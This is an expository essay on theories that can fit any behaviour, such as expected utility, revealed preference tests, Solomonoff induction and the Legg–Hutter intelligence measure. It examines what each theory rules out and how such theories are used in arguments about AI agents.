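# Theories that fit any behaviour, and their use in arguments about AI agents and minds

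## What it means for a theory to fit any behaviour

Some theories of agents and minds can describe whatever a system does. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, can in its loosest form describe any behaviour as maximising something. Universal learning theory, which dates from the 1960s, concerns an idealised learner with a hypothesis for every world a computer program could generate. The intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, works for both thermostats and people. The free energy principle, which grew out of neuroscience, covers any system that persists over time.

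All four appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. Writers use them to predict that advanced AI systems will pursue goals and resist interference, or to argue that some program has or lacks a mind. These are specific conclusions that could be false, so a theory compatible with everything can't support them without an added assumption. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs its own defence, and it is unlikely to get one if nobody states it.

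A *history* is everything a system has observed and done up to a given moment, in order. A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action for every history it might face. This is ordinary usage in the theory of AI agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines a policy as giving, for each finite history, either the next action or a probability for each possible next action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same probabilistic definition. A policy includes actions for histories the system never faces. For example, a chess program has a policy for positions that will never come up in any game. A record of what a system has done therefore covers only part of its policy.

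A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and an *outcome* is whatever the function assigns numbers to. Outcomes can be states of the world (the room is at 20 degrees), whole histories (the minute-by-minute record of how the room got there) or something coarser (the room is comfortable). An *expected utility maximiser* is a system whose choices have the highest probability-weighted average utility under some utility function and some beliefs. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to carrying an umbrella and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the walker takes the umbrella. An observer who sees only this choice can't work out the walker's numbers, because many others would lead to the same choice.

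### Counting what a theory rules out

The *empirical content* of a claim is the set of possible observations that it rules out. A robot that moves left or right at each of three steps and then stops has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences of moves. If a theory allows k of them, and nobody had any reason beforehand to expect one sequence more than another, then learning that the theory is true conveys log₂(8/k) bits of information, where each bit halves the number of possibilities.

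| Claim about the robot | Sequences allowed | Sequences ruled out | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes some sequence of movements | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Its opening movement is left | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| It never makes the same movement twice running | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| It goes left, right, left | 1 | 7 | 3 |

No sequence can refute a theory that allows all eight, but the theory cannot help predict which one will occur. "It goes left, right, left" is the most informative kind of claim about the robot's path, and any of the other seven sequences would refute it.

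If a lamp in front of the robot now shows red or green before each step, the policy has to cover 2 histories at step one, 8 at step two and 32 at step three, counting earlier movements that the robot would not have made. That is 42 entries with two options each, or about 4.4 trillion policies, not counting those that involve chance. Watching one run fills in three entries. A theory can get those three movements right and still leave the other 39 entries open, in which case it doesn't predict what the robot would do if the lamp showed different colours.

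Counting works here because the list is short. When the possible observations are endless, it is harder to decide which of two theories rules out more. Karl Popper equated a theory's empirical content with what it prohibits, but he obtained only a partial ordering of theories, as Einsiedler (2026) notes in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. In the robot example, "it starts left and ends left" rules out more than "it starts left" because it excludes everything the weaker claim excludes and two more sequences. But "it starts left" and "it ends right" each exclude sequences the other allows, so they cannot be ranked without counting.

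Economists have since tried to measure this. In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed measuring a theory by the share of possible data sets that it fits exactly, which is roughly the approach of the robot table. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed measuring approximate fit instead, and in the version published in 2026 Fudenberg and colleagues show why with two toy models. The data are two numbers between 0 and 1, so every possible data set is a point in a square. One model requires the second number to exceed the first. The other divides the square into a chessboard and allows only alternate cells. Each model fits exactly half of the possible data sets, but any point the chessboard excludes lies close to a point it allows, so the chessboard model can approximately fit any data set. On their scale, a model that restricts nothing scores 0, and a model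 that fits made-up data no better than a crude baseline scores 1. The ordering model scores about 0.30 and the chessboard model about 0.02.

The method used by Fudenberg and colleagues also changes how one interprets a model's good fit to people's actual answers. They tested a version of cumulative prospect theory, a well-known model of how people value gambles, with three adjustable parameters. They fitted it to the sure amounts that people considered as good as each of 25 lotteries, and it achieved 95% of the possible improvement over predicting each lottery's average payout. They then generated random answers, requiring only that these stay within the range of the prizes and respect a preference for better lotteries. The same model achieved 71% on average, so even three parameters gave it a lot of flexibility on these lotteries.

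Committing to assumptions about a theory's parameters restores its content. Einsiedler took several models of this kind and drew their parameters from the values that earlier research makes plausible, instead of fitting them to the data. The equations alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, and the assumptions about parameters excluded most of what the equations had left open. A theory restricted in this way can make wrong predictions. Prospect theory kept 66% of the predictive success it had when fitted, while disappointment aversion, a rival model in which people give extra weight to disappointing results, kept 3%.

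### Frameworks, theorems and hypotheses

People use the word "theory" for three kinds of thing, which differ in whether they could be false. A *framework* is a language for stating hypotheses. For example, we can describe the robot by its first movement and the steps at which it switches direction. All eight sequences can be described this way, so someone who adopts this notation has not yet predicted anything. A *theorem* is true given its assumptions. One example is that if the robot switches at every step, its third movement is the same as its first. This is true of every robot, including robots that never switch, so watching a robot can't test it. A *hypothesis*, such as "this robot switches at every step", could be false of the system it describes. Seeing the robot go left twice in a row would refute this one.

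A *representation theorem* proves that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some function. The proof does not show whether a given person or program obeys those axioms.

Most working theories are part language and part substantive hypotheses. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, described economic theory this way. He compared the language, which has no substantive content, to a filing system, and thought people should judge it by whether its categories are clear and each item has an obvious place. His example was sorting the influences on a price into supply and demand. This helps a great deal in the market for a consumer good, where it is clear who is buying and who is selling and few influences belong under both headings. In a speculative market, a rumour of a new profits tax could go under either, so the headings are still correct but not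 much use.

So a framework without content can be useful, and how useful depends on facts about the thing it describes. Writing down every movement of the robot over 1,000 steps takes 1,000 bits. If the robot switches only three times, the switching notation takes about 39 bits to record its opening movement, the number of switches and their positions. The notation saves nothing for a robot that moves at random. It can describe both robots, so the fact that it applies is no evidence about either of them, but the saving is evidence because it occurs only with the robot that seldom switches.

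People also build testable models within frameworks, and Newton's second law is probably the most successful example. *Whence the Force of F = ma?* (Wilczek, 2004) treats the equation as formally empty, since force has no meaning independent of the mass and acceleration on the other side. Whatever a body does, some force would account for it. Physicists get predictions by adding claims about the forces that actually occur, often without stating them: that mass stays constant, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, and that forces do not depend on velocity. Wilczek points out that none of these claims is quite true, but they are the part of mechanics that an experiment could refute. The equation gave physicists a common language for such claims, and with enough of them engineers can build bridges that stay up.

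### From a wide sense to a narrow one

A theory's generality does no harm in itself, but it is a mistake to establish a claim in a wide sense that covers everything and then use it in a narrow sense that does not.

Psychological egoism, the doctrine that people only ever pursue their own interest, is an old and clear example. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, sets out one popular argument for it, which is that people always act on their own motives, so they are always after something for themselves, and so everyone is selfish. The premise is a tautology, because any motive that moved Jones would be Jones's motive. The conclusion is a factual claim about what the motives aim at. Feinberg objects that a tautology cannot entail a factual claim, and in this case knowing whose motive it is doesn't tell us what it aims at.

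The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) illustrates the problem with two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save the others. Another pushes somebody else onto it to save himself. If self-interest just means doing what one most wants, both are equally selfish, and the word no longer marks the difference that made people care about selfishness. Defenders of egoism would reject that version because they intend an empirical theory that observation could refute. The evidence is rather unfavourable to that theory. Daniel Batson and colleagues found that people who felt strong empathy for someone in need were no less likely to help when they could easily escape the unpleasant feeling, or when they believed that nobody would know what they had done. Gregory Kavka's more modest egoism holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small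 or for friends and family. It allows for the soldier who throws himself on the grenade but still rules some behaviour out.

This sort of manoeuvre is often called a motte-and-bailey doctrine, a term from Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). A motte-and-bailey castle has a stone tower (the motte), which is safe but unpleasant, surrounded by enclosed land (the bailey), which is desirable but hard to defend. In the doctrine, the motte is a dull claim that nobody can overturn, and the bailey is the ambitious claim that its holders want. They retreat to the dull claim when challenged and return to the ambitious one when the critics leave. Shackel calls the simplest case a Troll's Truism, a mildly ambiguous statement whose trivially true reading makes an exciting but false reading seem credible. Redefining a word is one way to set up such a doctrine, and Shackel exposes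 it by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs. For example, "Everyone is selfish, so charity deserves no credit" becomes "everyone acts on their own motives, so charity deserves no credit", and the conclusion no longer follows.

Shackel was writing about what he took to be dishonesty, and he thought the diagnosis was always fatal to a doctrine. Both points seem too strong for theories of agents. One person may carefully prove a theorem and another may carefully apply it to AI, yet the slide may still occur between the two steps. Finding a slide also removes only one source of support for the narrow claim, which may still be true and have good evidence unrelated to the wide one. Seriously challenging egoism, for example, took Batson's experiments as well as Feinberg's logic.

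Three questions help to find the slide: what does the theory leave unspecified, what does it rule out, and what must someone add to reach the conclusion drawn from it? Newton's second law leaves the forces unspecified, and until they are specified it rules out no motion. To derive the orbits of the planets, one has to add a particular force of a fairly simple form, gravity, and astronomers can test that addition by observation. Egoism in the wide sense leaves the object of every motive unspecified and rules out no voluntary act. To conclude that charity is selfish, one has to add that the object of every motive is the agent's own welfare, which is what the egoist set out to prove.

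## Utility theory from 1938 to 1996: which choices can refute it

Economists had a problem like the egoist's. They explained a purchase by the utility that the buyer expected from it, but often their only evidence of that utility was the purchase itself. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases and leave utility out. He wanted to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as quoted in a set of lecture notes by Isaac.

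Samuelson's main condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, concerns only prices and quantities. If someone buys basket X when basket Y would have cost no more, that person never buys Y when X would have cost no more. Buying X in the first case *reveals a preference* for X over Y. Shoppers' purchases could refute this condition, unlike the claim that "people buy whatever gives them the most utility". In 1947 Samuelson asked for "operationally meaningful theorems", meaning claims that some conceivable data could refute. Einsiedler counts this demand, along with Popper's, among the ancestors of today's measures of empirical content.

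### Two shopping trips

Suppose that on Monday a loaf of bread costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and a buyer takes 1 loaf and 2 cheeses. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the buyer takes 2 loaves and 1 cheese. The buyer spends 5 each day, though the other day's basket would have cost 4.

No utility function that always rates more food above less fits both trips. On Monday the buyer could have bought Tuesday's basket with 1 left over, enough to enlarge it to 2.5 loaves and 1.25 cheeses. The buyer turned down that larger basket, so Monday's basket must have more utility than Tuesday's. The same reasoning at Tuesday's prices gives the opposite ranking, which is a contradiction.

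The refutation depends on the assumption that more food is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that utility maximisation has no testable implications without some such restriction. A utility function that rates every basket the same fits any purchases, since a buyer who is indifferent between all baskets maximises utility by taking any of them.

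These baskets also have less silly explanations. Someone who wants two cheeses with every loaf on Mondays, and two loaves with every cheese on Tuesdays, would buy exactly these baskets. This buyer always wants more food, but an observer has to count Monday's bread and Tuesday's bread as different goods. If the same goods on different dates count as different goods, no two purchases can conflict, because no date repeats.

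The buyer may also care about something the observer missed. Say the buyer bought two coffees on Tuesday and none on Monday, when a coffee cost 1. With the coffees included, Tuesday's purchases would have cost 6 at Monday's prices, but the buyer spent only 5 on Monday. Monday's choice therefore doesn't reveal a preference for Monday's purchases over Tuesday's, and the contradiction disappears. Varian (1988) asked whether an unseen good could always remove the contradiction in this way, and found that it essentially could. So two purchases can refute utility maximisation only if the observer has a roughly complete list of what the buyer cares about.

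### Afriat's theorem

Over more than two shopping trips, a buyer's choices can form a circle (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) even though no two of them conflict. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, excludes every such circle in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one chosen over it. Anyone who maximises a utility function that favours more goods will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that a buyer whose finite list of purchases satisfies GARP could have been maximising such a function.

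Afriat's proof assigns two numbers to each trip t: a utility level u_t, and a positive number λ_t for how much one more unit of money was worth on that trip. For every pair of trips s and t, these numbers have to satisfy

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices).

For the bread and cheese, the difference in brackets is 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions. Tuesday's utility must therefore be below Monday's by at least λ_Monday, and Monday's must be below Tuesday's by at least λ_Tuesday. Both conditions cannot hold if λ_Monday and λ_Tuesday are positive, because each day's utility would have to be lower than the other's.

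Suppose the buyer had instead taken 3 loaves and 1 cheese on Monday, when bread was cheap, and 1 loaf and 3 cheeses on Tuesday. Each basket still costs 5 on the day it is bought, but the other day's basket would have cost 7. The inequalities now hold with both utilities at 0 and both values of λ at 1, and Afriat's recipe turns these numbers into a utility function. Apart from a constant, a basket's utility is its cost at Monday's or Tuesday's prices, whichever is lower. Nothing the buyer could afford on Monday has a utility above 5, and Monday's basket has exactly 5. The same is true of Tuesday and its basket.

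Functions built this way are always continuous and concave, which means roughly that they have no jumps and that extra amounts are worth less and less. So adding these two assumptions to "more is better" makes calculation easier, but it doesn't rule out any additional finite record of purchases.

*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) turned these results into a practical test that works without assuming a form for the utility function. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) applied it to 38 long-term patients at a state hospital who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and admission to dances. Over seven weeks the experimenters doubled some prices and halved others, and nine patients made choices that violated GARP.

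Varian measured how serious the contradictions were with Afriat's index, which shows how far a buyer's budgets must shrink before the contradictions go away. The bread-and-cheese buyer with the contradictory baskets scores 0.8, as if wasting a fifth of the money. The worst patient scored 0.81 and the other eight violators scored 0.91 or more. Varian took these scores as evidence for the standard model.

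### Would random choices have passed?

Passing such a test means little if almost anyone would pass. Suppose a shopper spends exactly 5 on each of the two trips but picks at random among the baskets at that price. The choices contradict each other only if the shopper could have afforded Monday's basket on Tuesday and Tuesday's basket on Monday. A third of each day's options meet this condition, so the chance that both baskets do is 1 in 9. A random shopper would therefore look like a utility maximiser eight times out of nine.

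Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed this as a general check on revealed preference tests. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, applied it to two experiments:

| What people chose between | Random choosers who violate GARP | Real subjects who violate GARP |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of dividing money between themselves and a partner | 75% | 9% |
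| Gambles with larger prizes or better odds | 91% | 44% |

Both tests were fairly demanding, and people did much better than chance on them. Many tests on ordinary household data are weaker. If a family's income grows while relative prices hardly move, each year the family can afford everything it could have bought the year before. The budget lines never cross, so no pattern of spending can violate GARP.

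Andreoni and colleagues also criticise Bronars's check, since real people don't choose uniformly at random. They suggest shuffling the choices that subjects made, to see how often a mixture of different people's choices would fail. In one small example with two budgets, random choosers would fail about 12% of the time, while the shuffled choices would fail 25% or 0% of the time, depending on where the subjects' choices fell. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof. Their test assumes that a consumer chooses at random unless the data are hard to explain that way, and only then accepts utility maximisation. This seems like the right default for any system whose goals are in doubt, and it matters for the consistency tests that researchers now run on language models.

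Passing even a demanding test does not show that someone is selfish or sensible. The people dividing money often gave some of it away, yet a utility function over both players' payments described most of them well. Andreoni and colleagues also mention an experiment in which even very drunk subjects chose fairly consistently.

### Gambles and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

GARP concerns baskets whose contents the buyer knows. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, proved a representation theorem for gambles. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, gives a modern statement. It has four axioms about a person's preferences:

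- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, finds P at least as good as R.
- Independence: someone who finds P at least as good as Q also finds a coin toss between P and R at least as good as the same coin toss between Q and R. This holds for every R and every bias of the coin.
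- Continuity: if Q ranks between P and R, then some mixture of P and R is at least as good as Q, and some other mixture is no better than Q. No outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can build this function from the person's preferences by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 100. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that the person is indifferent between having it for sure and some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The percentage chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the middle outcome's utility. For example, if the worst outcome is nothing and the best is five million, someone who is indifferent between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million gives the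 million a utility of 90. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent chance of the best one, so every gamble reduces to a single percentage, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher percentage.

Real people may not satisfy the axioms. Critics of completeness doubt that anyone has a preference between every pair of gambles, and think that some alternatives are too different to compare. The theorem doesn't require people to calculate anything in their heads. Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage, whom Lopez-Wild quotes, claimed only that people behave *as if* they compared expected utilities, and thought that successful prediction was the only test of this claim. The axioms also take the list of outcomes as given, and the proof works for any set of labels, whether "nothing" is one outcome or several.

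### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It can be presented as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with the following prizes in millions. The last two columns give expected utilities for someone who assigns 0 to winning nothing, 90 to one million and 100 to five million.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected utility | With a special "nothing" in B |
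|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. No utility for a million fits both of the common preferences, since the first requires it to be above 90.9 and the second requires it to be below 90.9.

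A defender of expected utility can reply that the table leaves out part of an outcome. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 wins nothing after refusing a certain million, which is surely worse than simply winning nothing. Counting this as a separate outcome is an example of fine individuation, which treats two outcomes as different if their circumstances differ in any way, including the path that led to them. If the special "nothing" has a utility of −50, then B's expected utility falls to 89.6 and both popular choices maximise expected utility.

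This is a sensible account of regret, and it can be tested. In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory in which the value of a result depends on what the rejected option would have paid. On their theory, people's choices can depend on whether the same ticket decides both options or each has its own draw, and experimenters can check this. But a defender who adds the special outcome only because somebody chose A and D has given up the one observation that could have counted against utility theory.

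### Which differences may count

Fine individuation can also rescue choices that look much less reasonable. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a traveller who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering is frightening, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing is dull. But the traveller prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem to violate transitivity. They become consistent if staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering count as different outcomes. The traveller then ranks home instead of Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering. Nobody can choose between the two ways of staying at home, so nothing the traveller does could contradict this ranking. Individuating outcomes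 by whole histories, in the same way, makes any policy of an AI system optimal under some utility function.

Broome answers that rationality must limit which differences count. Two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to care how one came to stay at home, the traveller is consistent. If it isn't, rationality requires indifference between the two ways of staying at home, and the preferences are circular after all. This is awkward for followers of David Hume, who think that reason can criticise how preferences fit together but not any single preference. On Broome's argument, transitivity doesn't constrain anyone's choices until someone has judged whether individual preferences are rational, and these Humeans reject such judgements.

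I think Broome is right about rationality, but his limit is less useful for prediction. To predict what the traveller will do next, an economist has to find out whether the traveller minds being a coward, but not whether minding it is reasonable.

In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier observed that decision theory has plenty of theorems but no agreed interpretation. The theorems can't settle what "utility" means, because they hold under every interpretation, so the choice of meaning depends on what one wants the theory for. Someone modelling corporations might let "utility" mean money profit, which makes the theory empirical, and a firm that knowingly passes up profit then counts against it. Profit is the wrong meaning for a theory of practical rationality, because people reasonably want other things, so Dreier asked what "utility" could mean in that case.

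On one interpretation, utility measures how good an outcome really is. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, this would allow the theory to assess choices that a person has never faced. Bermúdez objects that such a theory couldn't guide action, because people can't use the relation "better than" directly when deciding what to do.

Another candidate is whatever the person is aiming at, but an observer might infer those aims from the person's latest action. Adrian Piper's *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes Sylvester, who decides that he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet. He then finds himself writing poetry, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients, and he regrets the money he is losing. An observer could insist that Sylvester's priorities must have changed, but if the observer revises them to fit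 every action, no action can go against them. Piper thinks this misdescribes Sylvester, who knows that he is sacrificing his happiness.

Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that choices can't be consistent or inconsistent on their own, because they aren't statements, which can contradict each other. Whether two choices clash depends on what the chooser is trying to do. Suppose a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had been another. This violates a standard consistency condition, which requires that adding an option shouldn't make someone switch between the options that were already there. But the guest wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if offered a choice between tea and cocaine, because they would learn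 something about the host from the extra option.

Sen's examples also suggest when redescribing an outcome is legitimate. "Taking the last apple" is a good description because we know about table manners from elsewhere, and because it lets us predict that the same guest will leave the last biscuit, and will eat the last apple when alone. If both predictions failed, manners would be a poor explanation of the guest's choice.

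### A defence of flexibility, and ways to measure it

George Stigler and Gary Becker defended the wide use of utility theory in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They wanted to explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising as utility maximisation, while assuming that tastes stay the same over time and are similar from person to person. This assumption rules out explaining a change in behaviour by a change in tastes, an explanation that would fit any behaviour. The economist has to look for a change in prices or incomes instead.

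For example, people who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Stigler and Becker's explanation is that listening builds up a skill, so an hour of music produces more enjoyment than before. Because the same enjoyment now takes less time, people spend more time listening. Assuming fixed tastes is a useful rule for research because it leads economists to look for causes outside the buyer's head. But nobody can observe a stock of musical skill directly, and an economist who may assume any amount of it regains much of the freedom that fixed tastes took away.

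Economists can now measure how much freedom a particular version of the theory has, provided they first settle what the outcomes are. Fudenberg and colleagues did this for lotteries, where the outcomes are sums of money. Their measure, restrictiveness, is 0 when a model fits any reasonable-looking answers. They compared prospect theory with simpler versions of itself, one of which is expected utility with a single parameter for how quickly extra money loses its value.

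| Version | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Share of possible improvement on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.81 | 18% |
| Distorted probabilities only | 2 | 0.49 | 91% |
| Value of money and one probability parameter | 2 | 0.43 | 84% |
| Full prospect theory | 3 | 0.29 | 95% |

So expected utility in this form rules out a great deal, and people do much of what it rules out. Among the two-parameter versions, the one that distorts only probabilities rules out more and still predicts better, which counting parameters would not have shown.

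Selten's older measure, the share of possible answers that a theory fits exactly, works well for GARP, which allows 8/9 of the possible pairs of shopping trips. It doesn't help with the models in the table. As Einsiedler explains, a formula with a few parameters can produce only a thin surface of predictions within the space of possible answers. Its share is therefore zero, and every such formula counts as maximally restrictive.

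Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extended the newer measure to prediction methods that have no fixed equation. They gave lottery valuations to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, and asked it to write a program to predict such valuations. The model either wrote the program directly or worked as an agent that could run code for up to 20 rounds before answering. The two set-ups achieved 98.8% and 98.9% of the possible improvement in predicting real people's valuations, although the model may have seen these public data in training. On made-up valuations, with 100 examples to learn from, the model scored 0.33 for restrictiveness when it wrote the program directly and 0.03 when it worked as an agent.

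These scores depend on how the researchers generate the valuations. Full prospect theory scored 0.29 in the earlier work but 0.12 in this one, so a single score means little without a comparison. The programs help to explain the gap between the two set-ups. When the model wrote programs directly, it used a standard family of utility formulas for 92% of the made-up data sets, while the agent did so for only 10%. For real people's answers, both used that family every time.

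## Universal learning since 1964: what a learner for every computable world assumes

The language model in that experiment could have written almost any program, so its predictions depended on which of the programs that fit the examples it chose. Every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some hypotheses over others, because countless hypotheses agree on the data so far but disagree about what comes next. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed an idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis, so its inductive bias lies entirely in how much weight it gives each one.

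### Weighing programs by length

Suppose a learner receives data as a string of 0s and 1s and has to give a probability for each next bit. It assigns weights to programs for a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. These weights make up the *universal prior*. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see it as reconciling Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the facts, with William of Occam, who advised preferring the simplest.

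To predict the next bit, the learner discards every program whose output conflicts with the data, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1. If only two programs fit the data 0101, one might have 5 bits and repeat "01" forever, while the other has 9 bits and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the learner gives the next bit a 16/17 chance of being 0, or about 94%. If the next bit is 1 instead, the learner discards the shorter program and predicts with the longer one. On a real machine infinitely many programs fit any data, but the method is the same. Hypotheses can also involve chance, like a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

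Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this learner makes a limited amount of error. Let μ be the true source of the data and K(μ) its *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the result as

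total expected squared error < ½ × ln 2 × K(μ).

For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence continues. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of predictions at least that bad is at most about 1,386.

The bound holds because the true source starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. When the learner predicts worse than the true source would have, the source's share of the surviving weight tends to rise, and 1,000 doublings would take it to 100%.

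### What the bound leaves open

The bound assumes that a program could compute the source's probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, counts this as an inductive assumption like any other, though a very general one. The assumption may be true of our universe, but that is a question for physics.

The bound also doesn't limit when the errors come. On one possible machine, the one-bit program "0" prints 10,000 sunrises followed by permanent darkness, and every other program starts with a 1 and then works as it would on an ordinary machine. If "the sun rises every day" takes 20 bits on the ordinary machine, it takes 21 on this one. After 10,000 sunrises both hypotheses fit perfectly, but the learner still favours darkness by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. It is badly wrong the next morning and then recovers. The bound for a 21-bit source is about 7, so it easily allows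 this mistake.

A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes every description length by at most the length of the translator. That length is fixed, so it becomes negligible as the data grow without limit, but real data are finite. If the translator has a million bits, the limit on total error for the 1,000-bit source rises from 347 to about 347,000. Sterkenburg points out that for any given string, we can choose two machines whose description lengths for it differ by any amount we like.

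The universal prior is defined using a universal Turing machine, and choosing the machine amounts to choosing the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter call the prior "completely objective", and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's overview of the subject, treats the old problem of choosing a prior as solved. Both claims seem too strong, because the machine still has to be chosen.

Another difficulty is that no program can make these predictions. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Take any program that predicts bits, and build a string by repeatedly adding a bit that the program gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this string, but the predictor will never learn it. So no computable learner can eventually learn every computable string.

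Solomonoff's method depends on the choice of machine and isn't computable. Its defenders tend to reply that predictions converge in the long run and that we can approximate the method. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that they can't give both replies, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even a learner with an arbitrarily small average gap from the universal predictor can, in infinitely many environments, make a total error that grows exponentially with the environment's description length. The learner in the proof predicts badly only after openings to which the universal predictor assigns extremely low probability. These openings hardly affect the average, but each of them is certain to occur in some environment.

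### No free lunch

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved one of the *no free lunch* theorems, which concern what a learner can achieve without assumptions about the problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state this theorem for problems with two possible labels in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Averaged over all such problems, every learner labels 50% of unseen examples correctly.

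Suppose a learner has seen eight photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and has to label two more. The correct labels for those two could be any of four combinations. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two and neither right in one, so it averages one correct label out of two across the four. A learner that ignored the first eight photographs would have the same average.

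This average counts every labelling equally, and Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems aren't distributed that way. At most 1 in 512 strings can be compressed by 10 bits or more, so nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average have no pattern to learn. Real data do have patterns, and when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in a range of data sets, most came out far shorter than a plain listing. Networks designed for images could even learn from tables about flight delays and clicks, once the researchers rearranged the tables as pictures. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave simple number sequences much higher probability than complex ones, and similar networks with random weights also preferred simple sequences.

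I think this is a good answer to anyone who uses Wolpert's theorem to show that general-purpose learning is impossible. But it relies on a further fact about the world, that the problems people care about have short descriptions of the kind that networks favour. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues more generally that we can justify a learner relative to a set of hypotheses, but we can't show that any such set will work well whatever the world is like.

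### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's learner to an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI weights every computable environment by the universal prior, updates the weights from its history, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite.

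Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In the version with discounting, a policy π scores

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that π can expect in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score, as it must, because it maximises average reward using these same weights. The measure gives a score to any policy, including that of a rock, so it can't tell us whether something is an agent, a question for which researchers have since tried other tests based on description length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

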